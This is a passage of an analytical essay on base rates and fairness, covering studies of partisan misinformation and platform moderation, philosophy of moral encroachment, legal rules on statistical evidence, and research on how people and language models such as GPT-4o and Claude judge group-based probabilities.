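The class people argue about most is the political side a claim comes from. In the Twitter study mentioned earlier, Mosleh and his co-authors drew 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags. They recorded which news sites each user linked to in the month before the 2020 election, and checked nine months later which users Twitter had suspended. The two sides' suspension rates differed by a factor of 4.4, and their numbers of links to low-quality sites differed by a factor of four.

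The similarity between the 4.4 and the four does not show that Twitter was being roughly fair, because a neutral rule does not have to preserve proportions. For example, a platform might suspend anyone with at least three false posts out of 50. If each post has a 1% chance of being false in one group and a 4% chance in the other, and posts are independent, the platform will suspend about 1.4% of the first group and 32% of the second. False posts are four times as common in the second group, but suspensions are more than twenty times as common, and another neutral rule would give another ratio.

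The example supports the researchers' more cautious conclusion that unequal penalties alone do not show bias. One of them, David Rand, said that their basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

Such a comparison depends on who decides what counts as low quality. Mosleh and his co-authors used 60 news sites, the 20 highest-volume sites in each of three categories (mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sites, and so did a group of 970 laypeople balanced between Republicans and Democrats. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the difference remained even when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced group rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* fairly high,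 as well as *The New York Times*, so it did not simply mark down right-leaning outlets.

These ratings are a good answer to the objection that liberal fact-checkers created the difference. But they apply to whole sites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

Renault and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at X's Community Notes on individual posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Posts by Republicans received 60% of the 218,382 notes that users proposed and 70% of the notes that passed. A note needs agreement across the two sides to pass, which should have reduced the imbalance if it had come from Democrats attacking their opponents. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, for example, but only 13 passed.

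The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers decide who is a Republican. Renault and colleagues used two methods based on an account's social connections and a third in which a language model read its posts. When they included only accounts on which at least two methods agreed, the ratio of Republicans' flagged posts to Democrats' was 2.3. Using a single connection-based method lowered the ratio to 1.7 with one and 2.1 with the other.

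Selection is a harder problem, because people choose which posts to check. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and fact-checkers examine a random 300 from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find about 30 false claims in the first group and 10 in the second, although the groups are equally accurate. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a similar imbalance on X, where Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to ask for a fact-check of a post by a Republican than of one by a Democrat.

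Renault and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that Democrats posted more in a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", dating from 2014 to 2024, and this held even after Elon Musk bought the platform and Republicans' share rose considerably. They also found that notes on Republicans' posts passed more often than notes on Democrats', whereas in the invented example 10% of the checked claims are false in both groups. That difference remained after they controlled for the post's topic and the account's followers, verified status and number of posts.

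But a note's failure to pass doesn't show that the post was accurate. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that most notes never get enough ratings for a decision. In its data, 8.9% of all human-written notes passed, compared with 68.5% of those that completed the evaluation, which implies that only about 13% completed it. If notes on Republicans' posts attracted more ratings, they could pass more often without being right more often. Taking followers into account makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Finding out how often each party's posts are false would require checking a random sample of posts, including those that nobody had flagged.

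### From a party's record to a single claim

Even if the difference between the parties is real, a judge should be slow to use it as the prior for a new claim, partly because it varies by topic. In the data from Renault and colleagues, Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health and 64% of those about the economy. That is 4.5 times as many as Democrats for health and 1.8 times for the economy, so the overall ratio of 2.3 is wrong for both.

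More specific information is often available. The proposed notes covered 162,228 posts from 39,140 accounts, an average of about four each, so a judge could check some accounts' own records. The accounts a user follows can also help. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) used PolitiFact fact-checks to score public figures on how often they made false or inaccurate statements. Users who followed figures with worse scores shared news from lower-quality outlets, even after the study controlled for their ideology. Knowing whom someone follows therefore adds to what a judge could learn from their politics. The stronger claim, that it screens off their politics, would be true only if their politics then added nothing.

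Party also has a small effect compared with ordinary evidence. For posts with a proposed note, the odds that the note passes are about 1.6 times as high if the author is a Republican, while the fact-checker's document changes the odds by a factor of 9. A judge who has examined a claim properly will usually have evidence that matters much more than the author's party.

Mosleh and his co-authors do not recommend using party as a prior for individual claims. They warn that people who share content on social media are unrepresentative of the public, so the pattern may not hold for the average conservative or liberal. The pattern also does not show that conservatives are psychologically more inclined to share misinformation. Conservatives may have seen more of it, perhaps because conservative politicians and commentators were sharing more of it at the time.

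Rates measured in one period may not hold in the next. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022 for Republicans and fell from 0.8% to 0.3% for Democrats. A judge still using the earlier Republican figure in 2021 would have had a base rate about half as high as it should have been.

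Mosleh and his co-authors accept that the pattern could differ at other times. Reason magazine suggests that the pattern depends on events, since Trump's supporters were naturally more likely to share claims about a stolen election in 2020, and Democrats were surely more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. But it gives no figures for the Democrats' excuses, and it also mentions research in which conservatives shared more links to fake news sites during the 2016 campaign.

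*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* presents a mathematical model in which two sides compete for public opinion, and the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. If real parties behaved this way, the gap in misinformation between them would change with their popularity. But Mosleh and his co-authors found the same association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included data from 16 countries. The direction of the difference seems to have been more stable than its size.

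A judge who uses any of these rates has to keep updating them, but the more data she already has, the less each new claim should change them. If her 10% for B is based on ten claims, one of them true, another true claim raises the rate to 2 out of 11, or 18%. If it is based on 1,000 claims, another true claim raises it only to 10.1%. The larger sample gives a better estimate as long as B stays the same. If B hires better reporters, though, a judge with the larger sample will take much longer to notice the improvement unless she gives older claims less weight.

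## Moral and legal reasons to set accurate base rates aside

Even if the fact-checker has the right base rate for B, there may be some ways she shouldn't use it. Jurors are not allowed to convict a man because most defendants are guilty, and many people think it wrong to guess a stranger's job from his race, however good the statistics are. Philosophers disagree about whether such guesses are irrational as well as wrong. Courts mostly avoid that question. They control what jurors hear and what they may decide, but don't regulate jurors' private opinions.

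### Who could be wronged

Discounting a claim can wrong people, even though the claim itself has no interests and can't be treated unfairly. Suppose a reporter at news outlet B writes that a builder bribed a safety inspector, and a fact-checker believes the story less because B published it. If the story is true, she has slighted an honest reporter and left the builder's tenants without a warning. If it is false, she has spared the builder from a false accusation. Telling her to be fair doesn't help until she knows what she owes each of these people.

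The reporter is complaining of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. It happens when a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker too little credibility, which wrongs her as someone who has knowledge to pass on. Saint-Croix (2025), in *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, gives the example of a listener who trusts a speaker less because of her race, which is irrelevant to what she knows and outside her control. B's record, by contrast, bears directly on whether B's next claim is true, and B could improve it by checking its stories. A low prior for B as an outlet is therefore not prejudice in this sense.

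The reporter has a better case than her employer. If 90% of her own stories are true, a documented one is 99% likely to be true, and a fact-checker who gives it B's usual 50% gives her far less credibility than she deserves. If the story had no byline, that is an honest mistake. If the fact-checker saw the byline and didn't look up her record, or looked it up and didn't change the estimate, she can fairly say that she was judged only as one of B's people. The injustice comes from using B's base rate, though accurate, in place of evidence about the reporter that was easy to get.

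Priors about demographic groups are harder to handle. Saint-Croix points out that Fricker's account covers prejudice that is emotional and resists correction, but listeners can also absorb expectations about who is credible without any hostility. She thinks these expectations need a different remedy, which she leaves to future work. People subject to these expectations can speak normally and risk disbelief, or advertise their competence and risk looking as if they have something to prove. Saint-Croix cites interviews in which women of color described their care during pregnancy and birth. One said that medical staff treated her differently once they learned that she had gone to UC Berkeley. She sometimes mentioned it on purpose, and felt bad about it.

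In Bayesian terms, this patient was supplying extra evidence to overcome a low prior, as B does when it finds a second document. That burden is reasonable for a news organization that has published falsehoods, but the patient had done nothing to deserve it and had to bear it while she needed medical care. The strategy can also backfire. Saint-Croix cites research on hiring in which employers marked candidates down when they noticed impression management, and they noticed honest attempts more often than deceptive ones. She acknowledges that nobody has yet directly tested whether this happens outside hiring.

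### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, discusses the woman who handed John Hope Franklin her coat check at the Cosmos Club. The woman made some error, but to Gendler it doesn't seem to be base rate neglect, since most Black men there were staff. Gendler suggests that the probability that Franklin was staff may have been high enough to make her guess rational, even though he was wearing a suit. This is hard to accept, because his lack of a uniform had already made his race irrelevant. But Gendler's argument doesn't depend on this example, and in many situations there is no uniform to look for.

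Gendler describes a dilemma for people who reject a racial stereotype but live in a society whose statistics partly match it. They can avoid learning the statistics and remain ignorant of real facts, or they can learn them and then use mental effort to control the associations that come with them. As evidence of that effort, she cites findings that people whose automatic associations conflict with their sincere commitments do worse on mental tasks after talking to someone of another race.

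Both of these harms are epistemic, meaning they affect how well people know and reason. Gendler later goes further, concluding that life in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". In *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, Madva interprets her argument in this stronger form, as a tragic dilemma in which we cannot meet all our moral and epistemic requirements.

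The stronger conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because knowing a statistic is different from acting on it. Gendler discusses people who refuse to let insurers charge more in riskier neighborhoods once they learn that the risk is correlated with race. She allows that someone who wanted insurance to spread risk fairly could consider the correlation and then decide to discount it. That person would be fully informed, and equity would cost the insurer some money. The dilemma is more convincing for automatic associations, which people can't switch off by deciding to.

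### Whether moral stakes change what is rational to believe

Other philosophers deny that the guess about Franklin was rational. They defend moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified even when they have no bearing on whether it is true. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu argues that the standard of evidence for a belief depends on the moral stakes. Evidentialists reply that justification depends on the evidence alone. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu separates moral encroachment from doxastic wronging, the idea that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. Someone could hold that a belief is justified but still wrongs the person it is about, which would be the kind of dilemma Madva describes.

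Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, uses the example of a waiter called Spencer to argue for doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. Spencer has read studies finding that Black diners tip less on average than white diners, so he believes that the Black diner in his section will tip badly. Basu supposes that Spencer bears no ill will and has read the studies correctly. He might still wrong the diner by giving her worse service, but Basu argues that bad treatment can't fully explain the wrong. In another example, a security guard believes that a customer has stolen the purse she is carrying, but lets her go because he hates his employer. He treats her exactly as he would if he thought her honest, yet she seems to have a complaint against him.

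Many readers will share that intuition, but Spencer's reasoning is worse than Basu allows. A lower average doesn't show that any particular Black diner will probably tip badly, because most diners in both groups might tip well. If Spencer wrote down a probability for each diner and checked these against the tips he received, he could find that he was badly miscalibrated. An evidentialist could then criticize him without mentioning morality.

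The philosopher Jessie Munton identifies a related fault. In Basu's summary, she argues that people who start from an accurate statistic often tacitly apply it to the wrong range of cases. They might treat a tipping rate from certain restaurants in certain years as a fact about Black diners everywhere. The fact-checker could make the same mistake with B. If she had checked only the stories that readers complained about, 10% could be right for those and far too low for the rest. Basu accepts that this explains many cases, but not one in which Spencer has made no such error. An evidentialist can answer that cases with no error at all are rare, and that in those the fault may lie in what Spencer pays attention to or how he behaves.

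Moral encroachment threatens calibration only if it applies to probabilities as well as to outright beliefs. Fritz and Jackson (2020) examine this question in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, using the term credence for a degree of belief. They call moral encroachment moderate if it depends on the morality of a person's actions or options. For example, a shipbuilder may not be justified in believing that her passenger ship is seaworthy when the evidence makes it only 85% likely. Moral encroachment is radical if it depends on the morality of the belief itself. Nearly all defenders of the radical view exempt credences, so Spencer could be 80% confident without fault as long as he stopped short of believing.

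Fritz and Jackson argue that this exemption fails. In one of their cases, a woman with a history of drinking comes home with a wine stain on her shirt. A spouse who tells her that he is 90% confident she has started again, but doesn't outright believe it, still hurts her. The woman at the Cosmos Club would likewise still owe an apology if she said she had only been extremely confident. A defender could reply that a credence, unlike a belief, leaves the question open. Fritz and Jackson grant that this may make a credence less hurtful, but they don't think it makes the credence harmless.

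If credences are open to moral criticism, it's unclear what number a person should hold instead. Fritz and Jackson mention the possibility of discarding the offending evidence and adopting the credence that the remaining evidence supports. If the fact-checker did this for B, she would be ignoring the source, like her colleague, and would lose her within-group calibration as he did. Fritz and Jackson lean towards rejecting radical moral encroachment for both beliefs and credences.

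### Accepting a claim and giving it a probability

A calibrated judge could adopt the account in Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, because it concerns acceptance. Bolinger defines accepting a proposition as taking it for granted in later decisions and no longer looking for evidence against it. One way to check whether acceptance is rational is to rank the available actions twice, first using the proposition's actual probability and then treating it as certain. If the best action is the same both times, the remaining doubt makes no practical difference. At the Cosmos Club, it does make a difference. If Franklin were certainly an attendant, the woman's best action would be to hand him the coat check. If there is any real doubt, she should wait for someone in uniform, because waiting is only a minor inconvenience.

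Bolinger argues that mistakes of this kind, which might seem minor individually, do more harm when many people draw the same conclusion from the same visible trait, because the mistakes keep falling on the same people and limit what they can do. Someone who knows about the pattern has a stronger reason not to add to it. This resembles the acceptance threshold described earlier, which rises with the harm of accepting something false. Bolinger adds that high probability alone sometimes isn't enough, and a judge then needs evidence strong enough to dismiss the possibility of error.

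The fact-checker can follow this advice without changing any of her probabilities. She gives B's documented bribery story a 50% probability, so she can't assert that it is true or that it is false, but she can accurately call it "unproven". Without the document, the probability would be 1.2%, and a private reader could reasonably assume that the story was false. But the fact-checker's verdict would affect the reporter's career, so she would have a reason to write "we found no evidence for this" instead of "false". The tenants can act without deciding whether the story is true, because a 50% chance that their building never passed a proper inspection is a good reason to get one.

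High stakes don't always favor caution. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalizations for which high stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. People usually take moral encroachment to imply the opposite. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip propose a rival to moral encroachment. On their view, if the evidence permits both believing something and suspending judgment, moral considerations can decide between the two without changing what the evidence supports. This would suit people who accept permissivism, but it doesn't help when the evidence permits only one response.

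### What courts exclude

In US federal courts, prosecutors generally can't use a defendant's bad character to show that he committed the act. The Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that such evidence is relevant, but that juries are liable to give it too much weight and to prejudge a person with a bad record. Witnesses have less protection, since lawyers may present evidence that a witness has a reputation for lying. If B's editor were on trial for burglary, the prosecutor couldn't argue that he probably did it because he had burgled before. If the editor appeared as a witness, a lawyer could tell the jury that he was known for dishonesty. B's record of false claims is much more like a witness's reputation for lying than a defendant's record of burglary.

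Purely statistical evidence causes more trouble. In the Blue Bus case, as Bolinger presents it, a bus injures Jones in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses and the Green Bus Company owns the rest. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not, yet most people think it shouldn't hold Blue liable on the fleet shares alone. If instead each company owned half the buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was blue, a verdict against Blue would seem acceptable, although it would be less likely to be correct. The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts case in which the court held that mathematical chances somewhat in the plaintiff's favor were not enough.

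The fleet shares give Jones prior odds of 9 to 1 that the bus was Blue's and nothing more, since they would be the same whichever company's bus had hit him. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, because she is four times as likely to say "blue" if the bus was blue than if it wasn't. One explanation of our reaction is that a verdict needs evidence that depends on what happened in the particular case. Moss argues that probabilistic beliefs can be knowledge, just as full beliefs can, and applies the idea to statistical evidence and legal proof. On this approach, 90% might be the right credence in Blue's liability without being knowledge, because nobody has ruled out that Jones's accident was an exception.

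Bolinger's explanation is again about patterns. A court that relied on fleet shares would hold Blue liable for every accident without a witness. If there were 100 such accidents, Blue would pay for all of them although it caused only 90, and Green would never pay. A witness's mistakes don't all fall on one company. But if the court refused to use the shares and dismissed all 100 cases, 100 injured people would go without compensation, including the 90 whom Blue injured.

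Leaving out the fleet shares can also mislead a court that has a witness. Suppose 90% of the buses are blue, and a witness who is 80% reliable about either color says the one that hit Jones was green. The odds that it was green are 1/9 × 4, or 4/9, a probability of 31%. A court that heard the witness but not the fleet shares would probably hold Green liable, and it would be wrong in more than two-thirds of such cases.

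The presumption of innocence also keeps a base rate out of the verdict. Suppose 90% of defendants are guilty. A juror who used this as her prior would start at odds of 9 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would take her to 99%. From even odds, the same evidence would take her only to 90%. Her additional confidence would come from facts about other defendants. She might also be counting some of the evidence twice, since one reason most defendants are guilty is that prosecutors drop weak cases. The presumption requires the prosecution to prove its case and bars jurors from treating the charge as evidence of guilt, but it doesn't require them to believe that the defendant is innocent.

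Protecting people equally against wrongful conviction can lead to more crime. Gendler quotes an argument by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock about a minority group with a higher crime rate. They argue that convicting its members on less evidence would reduce crime overall, but would also convict more innocent members of the group. They cite a 2001 estimate that removing racial inequality from wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year. The estimate depends on a model of how punishment affects crime, and a different model could give a very different number. But few people who accepted the estimate would want juries to convict Black defendants on weaker evidence. They would be limiting what the state may do to a person, knowing that more murders would result, without denying the statistics.

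### When stating a probability is an act

Courts can leave jurors' credences unregulated because nobody else sees them. But an AI system acts when it tells a user there is a 10% chance that B's story is true, and the user may respond by sharing the answer, canceling a subscription or ignoring a warning. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose view Bolinger summarizes, treated legal findings as public assertions, which people should make only if the expected harm to those who rely on them is low enough. A chatbot's answer is less official than a court's finding, but it may reach far more people.

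A chatbot also rarely knows how its answer will be used. In another of Bolinger's examples, someone who reads old court cases to unwind concludes from the fleet shares that Blue injured Jones, and never acts on that conclusion. This is harmless, but a judge is not permitted to make the same finding on the same evidence. Both could ask a chatbot the same question. This favors answering with a probability rather than a verdict, because each user can then apply a threshold that suits their purpose.

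Shared use of a model makes errors worse in the way Bolinger describes. Suppose ten editors each reject a fifth of B's true claims. If they judge independently, all ten will reject only about one true claim in ten million. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, all ten will reject the same fifth. Real models' answers vary between conversations, so the overlap would be smaller, but still far greater than among independent editors. A published estimate might also help make itself true, because low ratings could drive away B's readers and then its best reporters, lowering B's base rate further. Gendler sees a similar self-perpetuating effect in discrimination by courts.

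These effects are good reasons for an AI system to be careful about when it volunteers a number and to say what the number is based on. They are much weaker reasons to change the number. If the system's best estimate for B's documented story is 50% and it reports 79% to be fair to B, it misleads the tenants, the builder and everyone else who relies on the answer. In *An argument for moral evidentialism*, Weber (2024) defends the principle that one must not assert what the evidence doesn't suggest, which reporting 79% would violate. Weber also holds that one should not believe what one must not assert. This second principle seems less secure, at least without exceptions, because a juror who has seen inadmissible evidence may be quite sure that a defendant is guilty but have no right to say so.

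An AI system could also openly leave out B's record, report only the document's likelihood ratio of 9, and let users supply their own prior. This is honest, and B could hardly object to it. But some users would mistake the ratio for a verdict, so the system would have to add that the document alone doesn't settle how likely the story is. Most users will then want to know how reliable B is, and the system should tell them.

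Keeping the estimate and restricting only its use works less well for guesses about individuals based on race or sex. Fritz and Jackson's objection applies to these guesses, because an accurate percentage can be as insulting as a verdict. If a guest at the Cosmos Club had asked a chatbot whether Franklin, the Black man in the lobby, was an attendant, either "probably" or "85%" would have demeaned him. The chatbot could instead decline to guess and tell the guest to look for a uniform, which would be more polite and more accurate.

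## How people and language models treat base rates about groups

Many people object, at least for some groups, when someone judges an individual by an accurate statistic about a group, but they often use the same statistics in their own estimates. Psychologists have reported this inconsistency in two language models, although much of it disappears once we consider the models' other answers.

### Rejecting an answer and then giving it

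Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. The two were equally likely according to 93% of respondents, while 7% chose the man.

Bayes' rule supports the 7% because about two thirds of US doctors are men and nurses also perform some surgery, such as removing skin cancers. Performing surgery is therefore evidence that someone is a doctor, but not proof. As with sources A and B, the evidence is the same for both people, but the man has a higher prior.

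Participants then read that another person had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 on how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was. The average rating was 2.28, well below the midpoint of 4. The average for accuracy alone was 2.31, so participants thought the speaker was mistaken as well as unfair.

This disapproval affected how participants used their money. In another study, 402 people read that one of the pair was a doctor and the other a nurse, which made it harder to forget that nurses might perform surgery, but 91% still gave the equal answer. Each participant received 30 cents and could share any of it with the speaker. They gave an average of 4 cents to a speaker who said the man was more likely and 10 cents to one who said the two were equally likely. The first speaker received nothing from 65% of participants, and the second received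 nothing from 31%. In a further study, participants gave up some of their own money to punish the speaker who said the man was more likely. The low ratings persisted when the speaker put the difference at only 8 percentage points, so participants were not just reacting to an exaggerated reading of "more likely".

People were much more tolerant about other jobs. When 604 participants considered a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, extinguished a fire or poured concrete, at least a third agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. On average, they rated a speaker who said this between about 3.5 and 3.8. Men make up a larger share of construction workers than of doctors, which could explain some of the tolerance, but the gender split among butchers is similar to that among doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that people may apply norms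 of equality more strictly to high-status jobs. The results for pilots fit this suggestion, because participants also criticized a speaker who said that a man who had talked to air traffic control was more likely to be a pilot than a woman who had.

The researchers then asked other participants to estimate the chance that the man was the doctor and the woman the nurse, or the reverse. Each participant then learned that one of the two had performed surgery and estimated again. Participants also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from each person's own figures. A similar study used a pilot and a flight attendant, and the evidence was a conversation with air traffic control.

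| Average estimate | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Is the doctor, before the evidence | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| Is the doctor, implied by participants' own figures | 87.7% | 72.2% |
| Is the doctor, as participants stated it | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Is the pilot, implied by participants' own figures | 94.0% | 63.1% |
| Is the pilot, as participants stated it | 89.7% | 67.8% |

Participants rated the man higher on average in both tasks. The researchers emphasize how close the stated averages are to the implied ones, and none differs by more than 6 points. But each difference narrows the gap between the man and the woman, from an implied 16 points to a stated 8 for doctors and from 31 to 22 for pilots. Participants may have adjusted somewhat for fairness. Mild base rate neglect would have the same effect, because someone who underweights the starting odds will rate the man too low and the woman too high.

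### Whether people contradict themselves

Different people answered the two kinds of question in these studies, so the researchers ran another study in which 348 people answered both. Participants did the pilot task, then some trivia, and then answered the surgery question and rated the speaker. Of these participants, 79% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and 71% used gender in their estimates about the pilot but not in their answer about the doctor. Even those who gave the speaker the lowest possible rating on every scale put the man's chance of being the pilot at 92% and the woman's at 81%.

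This is good evidence of inconsistency, but no participant gave unequal estimates for two people with the same evidence. Each participant learned that either the man or the woman had talked to air traffic control, so the gap appears only between the two groups' averages. Participants asked for both estimates together might have made them equal. The surgery question did present the man and the woman together, which probably made fairness harder to ignore.

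Some participants who said "equally likely" were also right, given their beliefs. About 35% of those who estimated how often nurses perform surgery said that none do. If only doctors perform surgery, then anyone who performs it is a doctor, and gender is irrelevant. Favoring the man anyway would be base rate intrusion. But if beliefs were similar across the studies, this belief justifies the answer for only about a third of participants, and more than 90% gave it.

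Another explanation from Cao and colleagues is that the raters were applying Bayes' rule to the speaker. A sexist and a feminist statistician could both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, but raters may think the speaker is more likely to be the sexist. If, for example, 20% of people are sexist, and 50% of sexists but only 5% of everyone else would make such a remark, then 71% of the people who make it are sexist. A rater could believe this and also believe that the remark is true.

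This could explain why participants called the speaker unfair, and they often used the word "sexist" when asked for their impressions. It explains the low accuracy ratings less convincingly, since a sexist can be right about how many doctors are men. Participants might distrust anything such a person says, but they had the same information as the speaker and could work out the answer themselves, so the speaker's character should not have mattered. The researchers did not test the explanation, and they point out that even if it were correct, participants' verdicts on the speaker would conflict with their own estimates.

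### The same questions for two language models

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave versions of these tasks to GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Both models were already old when the paper appeared in September 2026, so current models may behave differently.

In the main study, each model completed the pilot task, the trivia and the surgery question together in each of 840 conversations. On each of the four scales, GPT-4o's median rating of the speaker was 2 and Claude's was 1, compared with 3 to 4 from people. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time. When the researchers asked the surgery question without the pilot task, both models answered in all 210 conversations that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

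The models also received an imaginary 30 cents to share. Claude gave 15 cents to every speaker who called the two equally likely and nothing to any who favored the man. GPT-4o gave each speaker about 15 cents, despite rating one of them low. Vitali and Banaji had predicted that Claude would be harsher, because its developer, Anthropic, trains it to follow a written set of principles. The result fits the prediction, but the models differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that the principles caused the difference.

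Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models' answers on the estimation task were close to what Bayes' rule gives, as people's were. They argue that a model is inconsistent when it uses base rates in its own reasoning and then condemns someone else for doing the same, which they call Bayesian hypocrisy.

### Whether the models were hypocritical

The charge depends on the models' estimates of how many nurses perform surgery. In 99.3% of conversations, GPT-4o estimated that 0% do, and Claude gave the same estimate every time. Under that estimate, a nurse could not have performed the surgery, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. Before the surgery, GPT-4o gave the man a 73% chance of being the doctor and the woman a 27% chance. After it, Bayes' rule gives whichever of them performed it a 100% chance of being the doctor.

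The models' stated answers were close to this. GPT-4o's averages were 96% for the man and 95% for the woman, and Claude's were 98% and 99%. Neither model made the unequal judgment it condemned. Given what the models had said about nurses, "equally likely" was the correct answer and the speaker was wrong. The speaker was also unfair, because he gave a woman less credit than a man after both had proved they were doctors.

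The models' claim about nurses is strict and false. If nurses performed surgery a fifth as often as doctors, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and GPT-4o's starting estimates would lead to 93% for the man and 65% for the woman. But a false assumption is a different fault from hypocrisy, because better information about hospitals could correct it, while a hypocritical model would apply different standards to itself and to others even if it had every fact right.

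The pilot task does not support the charge either. In 99% of GPT-4o's conversations and 96% of Claude's, the likelihood ratio was again infinite, which implies that flight attendants never talk to air traffic control. GPT-4o's stated probability was at least 95% in three quarters of conversations, and Claude's in nearly nine tenths. Probabilities this high leave little room for a large gap between the man and the woman, especially in Claude's answers.

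The other jobs provide better evidence of inconsistency, because people who are not firefighters do put out fires. The table shows how often people and models rejected the answer "equally likely", followed by the average rating of the speaker.

| Job | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 7%, 2.28 | 0%, 1.81 | 0%, 1.00 |
| Butcher | 36%, 3.48 | 4%, 2.85 | 0%, 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 40%, 3.54 | 0%, 2.50 | 61%, 2.39 |
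| Construction worker | 42%, 3.82 | 44%, 3.58 | 1%, 1.54 |

Vitali and Banaji report that Claude agreed with the speaker about firefighters in 61% of conversations. Yet almost none of its ratings of the speaker were above the midpoint, so it must usually have marked down a speaker it had just agreed with. Its ratings averaged 2.9 for accuracy and intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with its agreement, and 1.9 for fairness and justice.

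GPT-4o's answers about construction workers are easier to defend. It agreed with the speaker in 44% of conversations, and its ratings averaged 4.2 for accuracy and intelligence but 3.0 for fairness and justice. Someone can call a statement accurate and still think it unfair to make without contradiction, whether or not they accept moral encroachment.

Even the result about firefighters calls for some caution, because both models' ratings changed substantially depending on whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first. The size of the change varied with the job, and people showed no such effect. Strangely, Claude rejected the equal answer for firefighters but almost never for construction workers, while GPT-4o did the reverse. The models' answers seem to reflect particular wordings more than settled views about fairness.

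A fairer test would use evidence that doesn't settle who has which job. Cao and colleagues had a version in which the man or the woman performed CPR, which both doctors and nurses do, but Vitali and Banaji used only the surgery version. If doctors and nurses perform CPR equally often, the evidence shouldn't change GPT-4o's starting estimates, which gave the man a 73% chance of being the doctor and the woman 27%. A model that gave those figures and then called a speaker inaccurate for thinking the man was more likely to be the doctor would contradict itself.

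### Questions on which groups differ

The surgery question may also be confusing because it can sound like a question about values. "Who is more likely to be a doctor?" asks for a fact, but someone who answers "equally likely" may mean that we ought to treat the two alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that tests of language models often leave this unclear. They divide the tests into three types:

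- Descriptive tests ask about facts. One question asks whether Black or white Americans are overrepresented in a certain occupation.
- Normative tests ask for a judgment that depends on values, such as which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful.
- Correlation tests measure what a model associates with each group, for example by having it complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

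Machine translation often has the third type of problem. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Cao and colleagues noted that Google's translation service turned the Turkish for "One is a doctor. One is a nurse." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The guess matches the statistics, but the user may have meant something else. Wang and colleagues favor showing the user both translations, which avoids the guess.

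A review of 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) classed 32 as rewarding models for treating every group the same. This is easy to test, because the tester can swap one group for another and check whether the answer changes. But such tests also penalize some correct answers, such as that US law requires men but not women to register for the draft. In another case where the sexes are treated differently, Claude wrongly stated that the military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

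Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions in each benchmark have an answer that distinguishes between groups, and half call for treating them alike. The four descriptive benchmarks cover religion by country, representation in occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One legal question is whom a synagogue may favor when it hires an executive director. The four normative benchmarks cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

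They score the answers in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model makes the right one. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes only when it should. It is the number of right distinctions divided by the sum of right distinctions and distinctions made when the model should treat the groups alike. A model that made 600 right distinctions on 1,000 questions that required one, and 200 distinctions on 1,000 that didn't, would score 60% on the first measure and 600 / 800, or 75%, on the second. A model that always answered "both the same" would score zero on difference awareness but could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

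The researchers tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had the best scores on the older benchmarks, at least 95%, but rarely exceeded 75% on the new measures. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers think difference awareness may depend more on how developers train models to behave than on the models' general knowledge.

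Adding instructions meant to reduce bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", lowered difference awareness on nearly every benchmark for three of the larger models. The effect was larger on questions about values, but it also appeared on factual questions. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. The asylum benchmark was an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more willing to grant one group's claim instead of denying both.

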